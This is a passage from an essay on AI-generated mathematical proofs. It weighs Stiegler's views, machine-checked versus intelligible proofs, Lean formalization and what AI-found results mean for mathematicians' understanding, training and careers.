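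Stiegler held that calculation cannot produce a bifurcation, a turn that nobody could have calculated from what came before. The 3-SAT algorithm is hard to reconcile with this, because with it a model overturned, without human guidance, an assumption that researchers had built on for 27 years. All theorems follow from axioms, including those that people prove, so a defender of Stiegler who said that the result was not new for this reason would also have to say that no mathematician has ever had a new idea. If Stiegler's claim means that machines can only continue existing patterns, these proofs refute it.

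He would have a stronger case about the questions. People had posed every one of these problems, in Riemann's case 167 years earlier, had decided they were worth solving, and had agreed on what the words in them mean. The Lean and Mathlib communities could certify 17 million lines in a day only because people had spent years agreeing on definitions for Mathlib. That work is close to what Stiegler called synthetic certification, in which a community creates the criteria that others then apply. It is also slow, which is why Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, oppose calls to have AI translate all of mathematics into Lean as fast as possible. They are generally optimistic about AI but think a badly run effort would probably do lasting damage.

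How long people will keep even this role is uncertain. A model can propose definitions and conjectures too, and predictions about what AI cannot do in mathematics have not held up well. In 2022 Fortnow wrote that computers were a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs and verifying them. Less than five years later, they were finding the proofs themselves. He still believes that the most famous question in his field, whether P equals NP, needs techniques that AI will not come up with alone, but he no longer predicts what it will prove next. But he also points out that OpenAI's October release solved fewer than one in ten of the problems the company had tried.

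### Is an answer a solution?

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, argue that a machine-checked proof is not enough to solve a problem. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check without understanding it, from an intelligible one, whose ideas people can grasp, pass on and use. The two used to go together, because nobody could construct a very complicated proof without grasping some of its ideas. De Toffoli and Duede compare OpenAI's answer about fluids with the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which gives 42 as the answer to life, the universe and everything.

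The comparison is funny but unfair, because nobody can use the answer 42. Many theorems in number theory begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and a mathematician who proved one of them now has an unconditional theorem, whether or not she can follow Alpöge's code. This kind of benefit matters most to Thomas Hales, who spent years getting a computer to verify his own proof about the densest way to stack spheres. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), he says he cares that mathematics is consistent and reliable enough to support science and civilization.

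Understanding without a complete proof also causes trouble. De Toffoli and Duede recall that in 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained that Thurston had explained the idea behind a great theorem on three-dimensional spaces but had not proved it fully enough. Jaffe and Quinn said such work could become a "roadblock" for others, who could neither rely on it nor get credit for completing it. Thurston's 1994 essay was partly a reply to them.

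Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, describe more exactly what a reader loses. Experienced mathematicians judge a proof partly by what they call its smell. A good proof shows which step is crucial, which steps are routine and why the strategy ought to work. This helps readers see whether the method would work elsewhere. It also makes the proof more robust, because someone who understands the strategy can often correct a wrong sign in a calculation. A program trained only to produce correct proofs may write what Klowden and Tao call "odorless" proofs, which leave all of this out.

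Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* describes an OpenAI paper in his own field that has pages of routine preparation and then introduces the crucial step deep in Section 4 as if it were obvious. Such writing would normally make him suspect that the authors were hiding something. The Lean version removed any need for suspicion, but he writes that it gave him no understanding.

Klowden and Tao see AI as a natural development of the tools people have always used to create and share ideas. They want people to develop it in ways that expand human thought, and do not conclude that mathematicians should avoid it. They expect mathematicians to leave more of the checking to computers and to spend more time on motives, experiments and rough arguments. They also warn of a flood of papers that are correct and new but add nothing to anyone's intuition. Mathematicians mostly proved things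 that other mathematicians found interesting when proofs took painstaking work, but once proofs become easy to produce, somebody has to choose which results are worth proving.

They wrote this in March 2026, when they still thought that deep conjectures were out of reach for an AI working alone. That judgement held for about seven months. Now that it no longer holds, their argument about understanding matters more.

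One of their examples resembles Stiegler's fear that automated knowledge would close in on itself. Tao had helped a website on open problems use AI tools to search obscure publications for existing solutions. Volunteers posted summaries of the results, including reports that the tools had found nothing. Later searches treated those summaries as authoritative, which made it harder to find solutions the first search had missed.

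A solution can also come too early, before work on the problem has led to other advances. In early September 2026, Tao (2026) argued that engineers did not need an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing water and air can break down, because they already compute flows well enough. Mathematicians valued the problem for the advances that came from working on it, and he feared that a mostly AI-generated solution would "contaminate" it as a source of further advances. OpenAI announced its solution five days later. By November the damage looked smaller than he had feared, because people had kept working on the problem and Alpöge and Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI, had produced a stronger result with a strategy that Tao could summarize in a sentence.

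### Readers for the proofs

Some mathematicians use the same tools without giving up any understanding. Mitchell Taylor explains in *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) how he uses AI to translate his own papers into Lean and improve his research. He already knows why his theorems should be true, and he uses Lean to check whether he is right. Torres reports that on the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another expert had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

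Taylor could learn from AI because he already had years of training, which students may not get. Klowden and Tao observe that many students already turn to AI almost immediately for their coursework, and so get answers without developing the skills the work was meant to teach.

Young mathematicians may also wonder whether anyone will employ them. In *The Future of Mathematics*, written the day before OpenAI's October release, Avigad (2026) found mathematicians' public reactions generally positive and encouraging. But the mathematicians who write publicly about the field's future tend to have permanent jobs.

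Young people who decide that AI will leave them nothing to prove may give up mathematics, whether or not they are right. Researchers left the study of foliations because they believed Thurston would soon prove everything in the field, so fewer people remained to understand what he had done. Alpöge's proof draws on some of the hardest parts of modern number theory, so only people with many years of training will be able to extract its ideas.

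OpenAI says it plans to work with academics to understand its results, and its arrangement with Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams is a good example. But that arrangement involves three leading specialists and one proof, while the October release alone contained hundreds. Critics object mainly that the company publishes proofs before they are ready. Buzzard has the impression that OpenAI published while some of its Lean translations were still incomplete, and Yuen wishes it had spent "a couple more prompts" on the writing. Fortnow is more forgiving because people have also published plenty of badly written proofs. He quotes a colleague, Noam Nisan, who thinks readers understand a messy proof better because they have to work out the details themselves.

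In *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, argues that universities rewarded new proofs because a new proof used to be a sign that somebody had understood something. Now that a program can produce the proof, he wants universities to reward "motivated explanations" too. O'Donnell's version of the 3-SAT argument would be an obvious candidate.

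Referees would find explanations harder to judge than proofs, because an explanation that helps one reader may not help another. AI can also write explanations, and Fortnow already finds that Claude writes up proofs better than the OpenAI model that discovered them. A department could avoid both problems by asking the candidate to explain the proof at a blackboard and take questions, much as Fortnow's adviser did in 1985.
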